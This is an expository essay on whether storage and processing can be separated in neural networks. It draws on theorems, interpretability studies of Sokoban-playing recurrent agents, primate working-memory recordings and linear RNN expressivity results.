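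Most trained networks are nonlinear, which greatly reduces the freedom to change coordinates. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag studied recurrent networks in which every unit passes its total input through the same nonlinear function, such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. They proved that two such networks with identical behaviour almost always have the same number of units and the same weights, except that the units may be in a different order and, for functions like tanh, all the signs on a unit's incoming and outgoing connections may be reversed.

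Suppose a single unit multiplies its input by b, applies a function and multiplies the result by c. If the function is linear, only the product of b and c matters, so b = 2, c = 1 and b = 1, c = 2 give the same outputs. If the function is tanh, an input of 1 gives tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 in the first case and 2·tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 in the second. The outputs of the tanh unit for many inputs determine both weights, up to a change of sign in both.

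Albertini and Sontag's *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* extends the result to networks with discrete steps and any starting state. It requires that for any two different starting states, some input leads to different outputs, which rules out units with no route to the output.

This supports the view that some systems have separate parts, because the behaviour of these networks identifies their units. But the theorem compares networks only with others of the same form. If we rewrite the state in coordinates that mix the variables, the system behaves as before but no longer applies one function to each variable separately, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also requires identical outputs for all possible inputs, which nobody can check on a real network. Other functions leave more freedom to change the weights without changing the behaviour. For example, a rectified unit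 outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so we can double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without any effect on the network's output.

### What opening the box can reveal

A researcher who has a trained network can replace its readout as well as observe its outputs, and replacing the readout reveals differences between the three designs for the ten-bit task. The list and the count each contain enough information for a new readout to determine whether there have been more than three 1s, but the running parity doesn't. Only the list contains enough to determine whether the third input was a 1.

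Gallistel's argument about facts that later computations might need applies here. Two machines can be equivalent for the present task but differ in how many other tasks they could perform using only what they have already stored. This difference gives "storing for later use" a testable meaning, which minimal machines leave out.

A network's connections can also contain traces that its outputs don't reveal. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) studies networks whose recurrent weights come from two lists of numbers, with one more list for the input weights and one for the readout. It describes each network by ten overlaps. An overlap is the average product of matching entries in two lists, or in one list paired with itself. In a linear network, four of the overlaps determine the output and the other six have no effect on it.

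In one experiment, two networks shared the first four overlaps but not all of the other six. Their activity and outputs matched, even when the inputs were noisy. A difference appeared only when both networks trained on the same task, and one got stuck for a while but the other did not.

Ger and Barak also asked whether the hidden overlaps record past training. They did not in linear networks trained with plain gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error. After training on task A, then B, then A again, all ten overlaps returned to their earlier values. With noise added to the training targets, the hidden overlaps instead drifted while the others barely moved.

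In nonlinear networks, three of the six hidden overlaps begin to affect the output, leaving three hidden. In simulations of ten pairs of twins from the equations for this case, each network first learned either to perform the latch's flip-flop task or to add up a stimulus. All of them then learned to imitate the same third network. With a little noise added to the overlaps, a classifier could still identify a network's first task from the hidden overlaps, but did no better than chance from those that affect the output.

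This memory is stored in the connections rather than in activity, and the simulations were small and idealised. The result also doesn't overturn the idea of a minimal machine. If we count training signals as inputs and the connections as part of the state, networks that learn differently are no longer equivalent, and the hidden overlaps become necessary memory for the larger system. As with Ashby's box, what counts as necessary memory changes because we have redrawn the system's boundary.

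### Are individual neurons the right parts?

Identifying a network's units doesn't guarantee that each has a function we can describe. Many researchers had concluded that neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts, and that other coordinates, learned by a second network, describe a model better. Several studies from 2026 dispute this for neurons in the transformer layers that process each word's activity separately.

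*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. It reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to steer models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The steering result matters more than a good label because it shows that altering the neurons has the expected effect.

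Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions based on neurons can be as sparse as those based on learned features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of the neurons in a model's selected subnetworks for each word or word fragment, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent.

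That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a neuron-by-neuron description can become long even if each neuron is clear.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods, including some that alter a network's parts, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. A plausible account of what a neuron does is therefore more convincing if it also outperforms rival explanations.

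If the favourable results do hold up and extend to recurrent networks, they would support the view that a network has real parts, but a part with one clear meaning can still have more than one function. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its connections hold something the model learned, and its activity helps determine the next word. The unit that held the carry in the small digit-adding network had an equally clear meaning, and the carry is both a trace of earlier digits and a result the network has just calculated.

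## State that is needed for computing when nothing past needs remembering

The network that added numbers digit by digit had to keep the carry because the earlier digits were no longer in its input. Extra state can also be useful when the present input leaves nothing out. A physical bit can need extra state just to flip, and a network that plays a puzzle game benefits from extra state even though its input includes the whole board.

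### Flipping a bit in continuous time

In the parity machine's table, an input of 1 flips the bit in a single step. A physical device has to make that change in continuous time. Suppose such a device has only two states and jumps between them at random. An engineer can vary the jump rates over time, but at any moment they depend only on the device's current state.

Let p₀(t) be the probability that the device is in state 1 at time t if it started in state 0, and p₁(t) the same probability if it started in state 1. Their difference, D = p₁ − p₀, begins at 1, and a perfect flip would bring it to −1. If u is the rate of jumps from 0 to 1 and v is the rate from 1 to 0, then

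dD/dt = −(u + v)·D

D therefore shrinks towards 0 but never becomes negative. To change sign, it would have to pass through 0, where both starting states have led to the same probabilities. The two cases could not diverge after that, because the device's behaviour would no longer depend on where it started.

D is also the determinant of the matrix of transition probabilities. This determinant is always positive for this kind of process, so the process cannot perform a swap, which has a determinant of −1. *A space-time tradeoff for implementing a function with master equation dynamics* (Wolpert, Kolchinsky and Owen, 2017) shows that adding one spare state, here called state 2, makes the swap possible. The engineer first moves anything in state 1 to state 2, then anything in state 0 to state 1, and finally anything in state 2 to state 0.

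| Start | After first move | After second move | After third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

People swap the contents of two glasses the same way, using a third. The engineer can make each move as close to perfect as they like if the jumps are fast enough.

The spare state holds a record during part of the flip. After the first move, the device is in state 2 only if the bit was 1, and wiping that state would lose the bit. But the device never holds more than the one bit it started with, so the spare state adds no information about the past. It only provides room to move the bit, and it is empty before and after every flip.

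Of the three small machines, only the parity machine needs a spare state. Wolpert and colleagues prove that an update needs no spare state if it merges states, and exactly one if it rearranges them without merging any. The latch needs only its two states, because its writes merge them and "hold" moves nothing. The delay line needs no spare state because each input merges its eight states into four.

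The need for a spare state distinguishes permutations from other updates, whether or not anyone would describe the permutations as computing. If we connect the delay line's last cell to its first, so that its three bits go round in a circle, its update becomes a permutation. It then needs a spare state too, although it only passes bits along. So the parity machine's need for a spare state is not a good physical reason for the natural guess that it is the one that computes.

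Spare states can also save time. With two, a bit flip takes two moves instead of three. A counter that goes through 16 values takes 17 moves per count with one spare state, five with four and two with sixteen. Something outside the device has to time the moves, because no fixed set of rates can produce such a sequence.

A similar limit applies when nothing is random. Suppose a number moves smoothly along a line, with a velocity that depends only on its position and the time. No such motion can carry every x to −x. The points 1 and −1 would have to meet on the way, and from then on they would move together. A second number, y, removes the obstacle by letting the point turn in a plane:

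dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x

Half a turn takes the point (x, 0) to (−x, 0). Halfway there, the first coordinate is 0 whatever x was, and the second coordinate, y, holds the value of x. By the end, y is back at 0. A recurrent network that updates in separate steps can multiply a number by −1 directly, without y. So whether flipping the sign needs extra state depends on whether the description includes what happens within a step.

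### A game in which nothing is hidden

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The whole board is visible, and it determines what every possible sequence of moves would do. An ideal player could therefore forget everything that came before each move and still play perfectly, unlike the mouse waiting for water, whose task was only partially observable.

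In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues nevertheless trained recurrent networks to play it. They wanted to know whether a network could learn to plan from rewards alone, without a built-in search procedure or a model of the game. Their main design has three recurrent layers that all run three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Every layer keeps 64 numbers for each square of the board and carries them over to the next tick and the next move. A later copy of this network has 1.29 million adjustable weights.

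After training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Guez and colleagues then made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which improved its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. At each of these "thinking steps" the network receives the same board, which gives it no new information about the level. The improvement must therefore come from further computation on the information it already had.

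Guez and colleagues trained a smaller network whose state they reset at every step, so it had to treat each board as if it were the first. It still solved about 95 per cent of the easy levels, so most of those can be solved without carrying anything forward. They then built the medium set from levels that this network failed in ten attempts. Because of this selection, results from the medium set exaggerate how often carried state helps, though they are a good guide to what it does when it helps.

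### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network. Six thinking steps improved its success on medium levels by 4.7 per cent, though the benefit began to shrink beyond 16 steps. Part of the benefit came from keeping the agent from acting too soon. On levels that it could solve only with thinking steps, the agent without them pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

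The researchers also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. They suspected that this gave the network time to plan, even though every step slightly reduces the reward. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

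In another experiment, they retrained the network with the option of standing still, which carried a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps it spent on the two stayed about the same. This is good evidence that most of the cycles serve a purpose, although some may be accidental.

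Decoders that predict the boxes' future movements from the network's activity support the same explanation. On hard levels, their predictions scored 51 out of 100 at the start of a cycle and 68 at the same point in episodes without one. The score then rose by about 1.0 point per step during cycles and 0.6 points per step elsewhere. The agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during these cycles.

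When a cycle ends, the board is the same as when it began, but the agent now does something different. Someone who watched only the board would have to look at the past to predict the agent's next move, so by the standard of Ashby's second observer, the agent has a memory, even though the game requires none. The minimal machine that reproduces the agent's moves needs more than one state for the same board, while a machine that played perfectly would need only one. The agent's state carries a trace of past inputs, because it reflects how long the board has been in view, but that is hardly why the state is useful.

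### Reading and rewriting a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues trained simple decoders on a similar agent to find out what the state contains (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). For each square, one decoder predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The decoders received only 32 of the numbers the network kept for that square in one layer, yet they predicted far better than decoders given the same square of the board itself.

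Together, the predictions for all the squares form a plan, with chains of arrows leading from boxes to targets. The decoded plan became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks that five thinking steps give the network. In some levels, the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used this plan by altering it. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added to its state the patterns that the decoders had learned to associate with never using the short route and with setting off along the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the layer altered, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random patterns of similar size. Making the agent push a box the long way round was harder, with success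 rates of 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

The most useful experiment for the question of memory used 200 levels with a corridor. One box is beside a target at the entrance, and another is at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor, and the agent can no longer finish the level. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking time, but it solved the vast majority when given enough thinking steps.

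Bush and colleagues then gave the agent no thinking time and wrote a small part of the right plan into its state. The agent could then solve levels that it would otherwise have failed, although the success rate depended on which layer they altered and how strongly. Supplying part of the plan had a similar effect to allowing more time to compute, as one would expect if the state normally holds partly finished work.

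### Where the network keeps the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that one can read much of the plan without a decoder. The network's three layers contain 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, the numbers represent future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

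The connections between channels build a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a path runs into a wall, the network produces negative values. These spread back along the path and erase its last few squares, so that another route can replace it. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

It is hard to find a separate store in this process, because the path channels hold the path found so far and the next update works on those same channels. Still, part of the arrangement resembles storage. When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, a short-term channel holds the earlier move and a long-term channel holds the later one. Until the first box has passed, the long-term channel protects the later move from the competition between directions, much as a latch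 keeps its bit until the next write. The later move then transfers to a short-term channel.

To measure how much the carried plan matters, the researchers replaced what certain channels had kept from earlier steps with values calculated from a single observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels and 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The board was in full view throughout, so the agent had lost only computation that it had already done and did not have time to redo.

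Each layer of the network has a "cell state", which engineers designed to hold information over many steps, and a "forget gate", which controls how much of it to keep. The layer also has a "hidden state", which it passes on as its output. Taufeeque and colleagues tested each of the three by replacing it with its average value at the first tick of every step. This lowered the solve rate by 21 per cent for the cell state and by less than 3 per cent for the forget gate. When they replaced the hidden state, the agent could not solve any levels. The network had learned to carry most of its plan in the layers' output, and made only limited use of the cell state, the part intended as memory.

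The same connections also seem to hold the plan and extend it. On boards much larger than those used in training, long paths fade before they are complete. The original network solved a zigzag level only up to 15 by 15. After the researchers multiplied the connections that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2, it solved the level up to 25 by 25, because the path lasted longer and reached further.

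In another test, the network started with two unfinished paths already in its state. One was 13 squares long and the other seven, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The choice depended on how many squares each path still needed, which could not be determined from the board alone.

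Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and connections in four more networks that they trained separately. But they all had the same design and played the same game. Some of their behaviour also remains unexplained, such as when the agent switches from one box to another.

### The same plan without carried state

A network can also form a plan without carrying anything from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a residual network (ResNet), which passes each board through a long series of layers once and then starts afresh. Decoders read a plan from its activity about as accurately as from the recurrent network's, and predicted about 80 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. The plan didn't improve from move to move, because the network had to work it out again each time.

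The ResNet solved 97.9 per cent of ordinary levels, compared with 99.3 per cent for the recurrent network. The gap was much wider on medium levels, where the ResNet solved 59.4 per cent and the recurrent network 76.6 per cent. Part of this wider gap may reflect how the medium levels were chosen, since the network used to select them also had no carried state.

So the same kind of plan is a memory in the recurrent network, where it survives from one move to the next, but not in the ResNet, which loses it after each move and has to rebuild it.

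Within a single move, however, the ResNet's plan develops in stages. Decoders trained on one layer at a time showed that the plan improved from the early layers to the middle ones. If we treat each layer as a step in time, the activity passed between layers is a state that carries partly finished work. A layer-by-layer description of the ResNet therefore includes a memory of intermediate results that a move-by-move description leaves out. An observer who looked only between flips could just as easily miss the spare state in the bit flip.

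### Erasing the state and waiting

The Sokoban plan seems to be both computation and memory, at different moments. The network is computing while a tick extends a path. Between ticks, the path found so far is a memory of intermediate results from the network's own earlier computation.

These experiments suggest a test to distinguish memory of intermediate results from memory of earlier inputs. An experimenter would erase the state, keep presenting the current input, and give the system time to recover. If the lost content comes back, it was an intermediate result that the system could recompute. If even an ideal system with unlimited time could not recover the content from the current input, it was a memory of earlier inputs.

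All three small machines hold memories of inputs by this test. If we erase the latch's bit and keep giving it "hold", nothing can restore the last value written. The delay line fills with copies of the present input, and the earlier inputs are gone. The parity machine computed its bit from earlier inputs, but those are gone too, so it can't compute the bit again.

The Sokoban agent should give a different result. Erasing what its path channels had carried over did serious damage, and the thinking-step experiments show that the network can build a plan from a blank state if it has time. These findings cover both halves of the test, but they come from separate experiments. A single experiment could combine them by erasing the whole state halfway through a level, making the agent stand still for a while, and checking whether it then plays as well as before.

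An agent that loses its state might be unable to recover a small part of its plan. Suppose two routes are equally good and the agent has chosen one before moving. After the loss, it could work out both routes again, but the board would not show which one it had chosen. That choice is a record of the agent's own past. The record has some practical value, because an agent that keeps switching routes wastes moves. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level with two equally good paths in which the agent took three steps to the right, returned to the start and then went left. A perfect player wouldn't need the record, since it could always settle ties by the same rule.

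The test specifies an ideal reader because a real system may fail to recover information that its input contains. For example, the network cannot solve some levels however long it computes, even though the board fully determines their solutions.

### What a limited reader can use

Ordinary information theory assumes such an ideal reader. Let B be the present board and M the best next move, with some fixed rule for settling ties. The board determines the move, so H(M|B) = 0. If S is the network's state, then

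I(M; B, S) = I(M; B) = H(M)

On this measure, the plan cannot add anything, because processing the board does not make it more informative about the best move.

In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure for readers with limited abilities, which they called usable information. One first chooses a set V of prediction rules that the reader can apply. H_V(M|B) is then the uncertainty about M that remains when the reader sees B and applies the best rule in V, and H_V(M) is the uncertainty that remains without seeing B. The usable information is the difference:

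I_V(B→M) = H_V(M) − H_V(M|B)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing can increase it.

Suppose three fair bits, a, b and c, are all visible, and the task is to compute their parity. A system has already computed p = a XOR b and stores it in its state. How much p helps depends on how many bits a reader can combine.

| Bits the reader can combine | Usable information from a, b and c | Usable information when p is also available |
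|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

The bit p helps only a reader who can combine at most two bits, because that reader can compute p XOR c. A reader who can combine three bits does not need p, and a reader who can look at only one bit gains nothing from it. Since p is the same in every row and adds no information to a and b, whether it is a useful intermediate result or a redundant copy depends on the limit we place on the reader.

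The Sokoban decoders are also limited readers. When Bush and colleagues gave them the eight neighbouring squares as well, the decoders that read the board improved considerably, while those that read the network's state barely changed, so the state's advantage shrank as the reader became more capable. They measured prediction scores rather than usable information in bits, but the pattern is what we would expect from the table.

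Taufeeque and colleagues also solved levels with A*, a standard search algorithm, which found the shortest solution from the board alone in a few seconds to 15 minutes. An agent with that much time doesn't need the network's plan, but one that has to move after three ticks needs it on many levels.

Bennett's logical depth describes the difference in terms of running time. Given the board, a very short program can produce a solution by trying every sequence of moves, shortest first, until one succeeds. The solution therefore adds few bits of information to the board, but finding it may take a great many steps. After a random write, by contrast, no program can work out the latch's bit from an input of "hold", but reading a copy of the bit, if one exists, takes almost no time.

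We can therefore measure a memory of intermediate results by the work it saves, but only after specifying which system would otherwise do that work. Taufeeque and colleagues compared how many positions A* had to examine on each level with how many thinking steps the network needed, and found little relation between the two. So a plan that saves the network many thinking steps may save A* very little search.

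## Experiments that try to separate storing from processing in neural networks

If storing and processing are separate, an experimenter should be able to change one without changing the other. Researchers came close to this in Sokoban by giving an agent extra thinking steps, which added time to compute but no new information about the level. They have also tried other approaches in brains, recurrent networks and language models.

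| Test | Result that would suggest a separation |
|---|---|
| Compare a task that only requires holding an item with one that also requires transforming it | The transforming task uses different parts or a different kind of activity |
| Erase part of the state, or replace it with the same part from another run | Only one of the two abilities suffers |
| Give a network that carries no state the whole history | It succeeds wherever remembering was the only difficulty |
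| Add storage without adding computing steps, or the reverse | Each addition helps with different tasks |

These experiments can support three claims, which differ greatly in strength. Storage and processing happen in separate parts of a network if damage to one part harms only storage and damage to another harms only processing. They are separate quantities if the amount stored and the amount processed can change independently, even when the same units do both. They are separate tasks if one network can hold an item but not transform it, while another can transform an item but not hold it.

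Showing that two tasks are separate is weak evidence that separate parts perform them. The latch can't count, and the parity machine can't do the latch's job because no sequence of inputs forces it into a chosen state from an unknown start. Yet each is one bit with an update table, and neither has a storing part or a processing part that the other lacks.

### Stable memory in changing brain activity

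When a monkey remembers something for a few seconds, many neurons in its prefrontal cortex keep changing their firing rates. This need not disturb the memory. Suppose two neurons fire at rates m + c and m − c, where m stands for the remembered item and c changes over those seconds in the same way for every item. The sum of the rates is always 2m, so a circuit that adds them can read the item at any moment.

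Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, looked for such sums in recordings from four macaques. In one task (645 neurons), a monkey saw a cue at one of eight positions and had to look towards that position after a three-second delay. In the other (479 neurons), a probe vibrated against the monkey's finger at one of seven frequencies, and three seconds later the monkey had to compare it with a second vibration.

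The activity changed so much that, early in the delay, it was no more similar to activity at the end of the delay than activity before the cue was. Yet two fixed weighted sums of the neurons' activity carried information about the position throughout the delay, and one such sum did the same for the frequency.

Murray and colleagues compared the fixed sums with new sums fitted to each quarter of a second. During the delay, the new sums identified the item about as well as the fixed ones. While the cue was present, the new sums did better, which suggests an additional, short-lived response to the stimulus. But sums fitted to one moment did worse than the fixed sums when tested more than half a second away from it.

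Three existing circuit models could not reproduce this combination. One holds a constant pattern of activity, much like the latch, so its memory was stable but its activity did not change enough. Another passes activity from neuron to neuron, like the delay line. Its activity changed enough, but the item was not stable in the fixed sums that the researchers' method picked out from activity averaged over the delay. One can construct other fixed sums in which it is stable. A randomly connected, chaotic network failed the same test. Murray and colleagues matched the recordings with a simple linear network that keeps activity constant along some directions and lets it change along others.

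The monkeys' activity therefore seems to have separable parts. These parts are directions in the activity of the whole population, so one neuron can contribute to several. It is less clear that one part stores and the other processes, since the monkey has nothing to work out during the delay in the position task. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* argues that changing activity arises naturally when a network loads an item into memory as well as possible, and its analysis of monkey recordings confirmed a key prediction of that theory. If that is right, much of the changing activity is part of storing.

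Whether a memory looks stable also depends on how its neural activity is described. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, analysed recordings from four monkeys doing three versions of an eye-movement task. The activity patterns changed during key phases of the task, but the relationships between the patterns for different items (their geometry) remained stable.

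For example, let the activity for "left" be the point (1, 0) and the activity for "right" be (−1, 0). After a quarter turn, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The distance between them is still 2, but a readout that uses only the first coordinate now gets 0 for both. In coordinates that turn with the activity, the memory would be constant. Calling one part of the activity stable therefore needs a justification beyond the geometry, which a fixed readout can provide.

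Murray and colleagues also pooled neurons that had mostly been recorded at different times, so they could not see how the neurons varied together on a single trial. The stable sums therefore describe average activity better than they describe memory on any one trial.

### Holding an item and transforming it

Suppose a person does two tasks, one that requires remembering which way an arrow pointed and another that also requires mentally rotating it by 90 degrees. If the tasks differ only in the rotation, a difference in activity between them might reveal what processing adds to storage.

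In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (2018), Masse, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on several working-memory tasks and let recent activity briefly change the strength of the networks' connections. Such a network can keep an item in its connections while its units are quiet. These brief changes are part of the network's state because they help determine what it does next. They differ from the lasting changes that training makes.

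The temporary changes were enough to hold an item if the delay was short. When a task required the network to transform the item, persistent activity emerged during training, and tasks that required more transformation produced more of it.

This looks as if connections store and activity processes, but a task that requires a transformation does not by itself determine when the network carries it out. A network set up in advance to turn an arrow could turn it on arrival and store only the answer. The delay would then involve no more processing than in the simple holding task.

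Other networks show that connections and activity can each both store and process information. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* examines a network with no recurrent connections, in which only temporary changes to the connections can carry information forward. The network was trained on tasks that require adding up information over time, so its connections process information as well as store it. Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, trained networks with and without such changes to remember an object. Both kinds kept the memory despite distractors, so activity can store an item even when the connections don't change.

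Masse and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about how networks tend to divide the work when both media are available. It supports the claim that the tasks differ, and perhaps that they need different amounts of activity, but it does not identify a part that can only store or only process.

### Why some networks can latch but not count

Some language models use linear recurrent networks, which are easier to train on long sequences than other recurrent networks. With a single state variable, the update is

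s(t) = a·s(t−1) + b

The current input chooses a and b. Both one-bit machines can take this form:

| Machine | Input | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch | write 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latch | write 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Latch | hold | 1 | 0 |
| Parity machine | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity machine | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Here a is the eigenvalue of this one-variable system. Many designs, including Mamba, restricted it to values between 0 and 1. This range allows the latch but not the parity machine, which needs a = −1.

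No other choice of a and b avoids the problem. If state p is smaller than state q and a is zero or positive, then a·p + b can't be greater than a·q + b, so the update never reverses their order. But an input of 1 has to reverse the order of 0 and 1, because it sends each to the other. The same obstacle arose earlier for a number moving smoothly along a line, because two points could not change places without meeting.

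Given a long run of 1s, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. Eventually, a computer with limited precision can't distinguish an odd number of steps from an even one. With a = 1 and b = 1, the state counts the 1s, as in one of the designs for the ten-bit task, but if sequences can be any length, the count outgrows any fixed amount of storage.

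Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. A linear recurrent network with limited precision can track parity on sequences of any length only if at least one layer can have a negative or complex eigenvalue. This holds for any fixed number of layers and state variables. Yash Sarrof and colleagues had already proved the parity result for networks whose state variables don't mix. They had also shown that such networks can learn every star-free language, including every language a cascade of latches can recognise.

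Grazzi and colleagues then extended the allowed range to run from −1 to 1. They trained networks on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256 bits. Networks with the old range did no better than guessing, while those with the new range got every answer right. Language models with up to 1.3 billion adjustable weights also trained stably with the new range and performed about as well as those with the old range.

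Counting modulo three requires a further change, because the network must cycle through three states and a multiplier of −1 can only alternate between two. Grazzi and colleagues proved that the state variables must also be able to influence one another in both directions, as the two coordinates of a rotating point do.

In these experiments, processing changed while the number of state variables stayed the same. The theorem also shows that a larger state cannot make up for the restricted update. This is good evidence that storage capacity and the range of possible updates can vary separately. But this separation is close to the undisputed distinction between a state and its update rule. It does not distinguish storage from processing within the state variable itself, which holds the parity bit at one input and flips it at the next.

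### The same formula in different arithmetic

Even the rule about negative eigenvalues depends on how the computer represents numbers. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) compared two common number formats using the same recurrence with nonnegative multipliers.

Floating-point numbers have a limited number of significant digits, so computers round after each operation. Rounding can make two different numbers equal, but it never reverses their order, so the argument against counting still applies. Rounding also limits the network that keeps a running count. In the usual 32-bit format, the count stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number and rounding gives the same number.

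Some integer formats wrap around instead. With eight bits, the numbers run from 0 to 255, and 256 becomes 0. If a = 1 and b = 128, repeated inputs make the state alternate between 0 and 128, starting from 0. The overflow makes this a parity machine, even though its multiplier is the same as for "hold" in the latch.

Rounding and overflow can also change whether a system is linear. Suppose a number format clamps every result to the range from −10 to 10. Subtracting 10 from −3 gives −13, which the computer replaces with −10, and adding 10 then gives 0. The same two operations take 4 to −6 and back to 4. In exact arithmetic they cancel out, but in this format they turn every negative number into 0 and leave positive numbers unchanged. Nowak and colleagues use this effect to make a formula that looks linear simulate any finite machine.

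They combine these facts with the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to show that what a network can recognise depends on which latches and groups its layers can supply. Their results show what a network can do with some choice of weights, which training may not find. The results support the view that memory can be distinguished from computation only at a specified level of description. An engineer needs to know the arithmetic as well as the formula to tell whether the unit counts or only holds a value.

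### When the whole history is available

Because a transformer can look back at every earlier symbol, it should succeed at any task in which memory is the only obstacle.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, tested this on the task a latch performs. Each sequence had 512 symbols, in pairs of an instruction and a bit. "Write" stored the bit, "ignore" did nothing, and after "read" the network had to supply the bit from the latest write. About 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore" in the training sequences, compared with either 98 or 10 per cent in the test sequences.

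A one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, made no errors in any of 100 training runs and needed only a twentieth as many training examples as the transformers. The transformers were usually right but made occasional errors on both kinds of test sequence, at rates that varied between training runs. Making attention focus on fewer symbols cut the errors about tenfold, but nothing Liu and colleagues tried removed them all.

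The latest write, which held the bit, was still in the transformers' input, but they did not reliably find it. Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do the task, and they suggest that attention sometimes fails because it spreads over too many symbols or focuses on the wrong one. The 2023 results show that a network can fail a memory task even when its input still contains the information it needs. They come from small trained transformers, so they don't indicate how often current language models make such errors.

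This counts as a failure of memory only if memory includes retrieval. Gallistel and King's definition includes it, because a read-write memory has to return what the machine wrote. If memory is defined only as information in the state, the memory was intact and the processing failed.

### Adding a separate store

Some engineers build the division into the network. In *Continuous Memory Machines*, Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) started from an existing design in which each unit has its own small network that reads the unit's recent activity. They call this record of activity short-term memory. It is a sliding window, much like the delay line. They add a long-term memory, a table of numbers that persists from step to step. A transformer reads and rewrites both memories at every step, and each memory can influence the other.

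The long-term store greatly reduced errors in a copying task, in which the network received 100 lists of ten random numbers between −1 and 1 and then had to reproduce them. The mean squared error was below 0.05 with the store and 0.31 without it, barely better than the 0.33 the network would get by always answering 0. In another task, the network saw a sequence of items and then had to name the one that had followed a given item. With the store, it was right 99.95 per cent of the time.

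The new design added a transformer as well as a long-term store, so Regan and colleagues also tested two networks of similar size without the store. One had a longer window of recent activity, and the other had a longer window and the transformer. Both did well at copying and recall, so those tasks mainly needed room to keep the inputs, whether in a long-term store or a longer window.

In the sorting task, the network received 20 items with priorities and had to return the 16 with the lowest priorities in order. Neither network without a long-term store matched the full design. An ordinary transformer with access to the whole sequence also had a larger error than the full design, 0.027 compared with 0.0041. The same transformer had almost no error at copying but did poorly at working out the parity of 40 bits, a task that nearly all the recurrent designs did well. Access to the whole sequence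 was therefore enough for copying but not for parity, which supports a separation between the tasks.

The persistent store also helped when the network had to learn a new linear function from 20 noisy examples. With the store, the network answered accurately 30.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.0 per cent for the version with the transformer and the longer window. This task required the network to combine the examples as well as keep them, so the result can't show whether the store contributed only storage.

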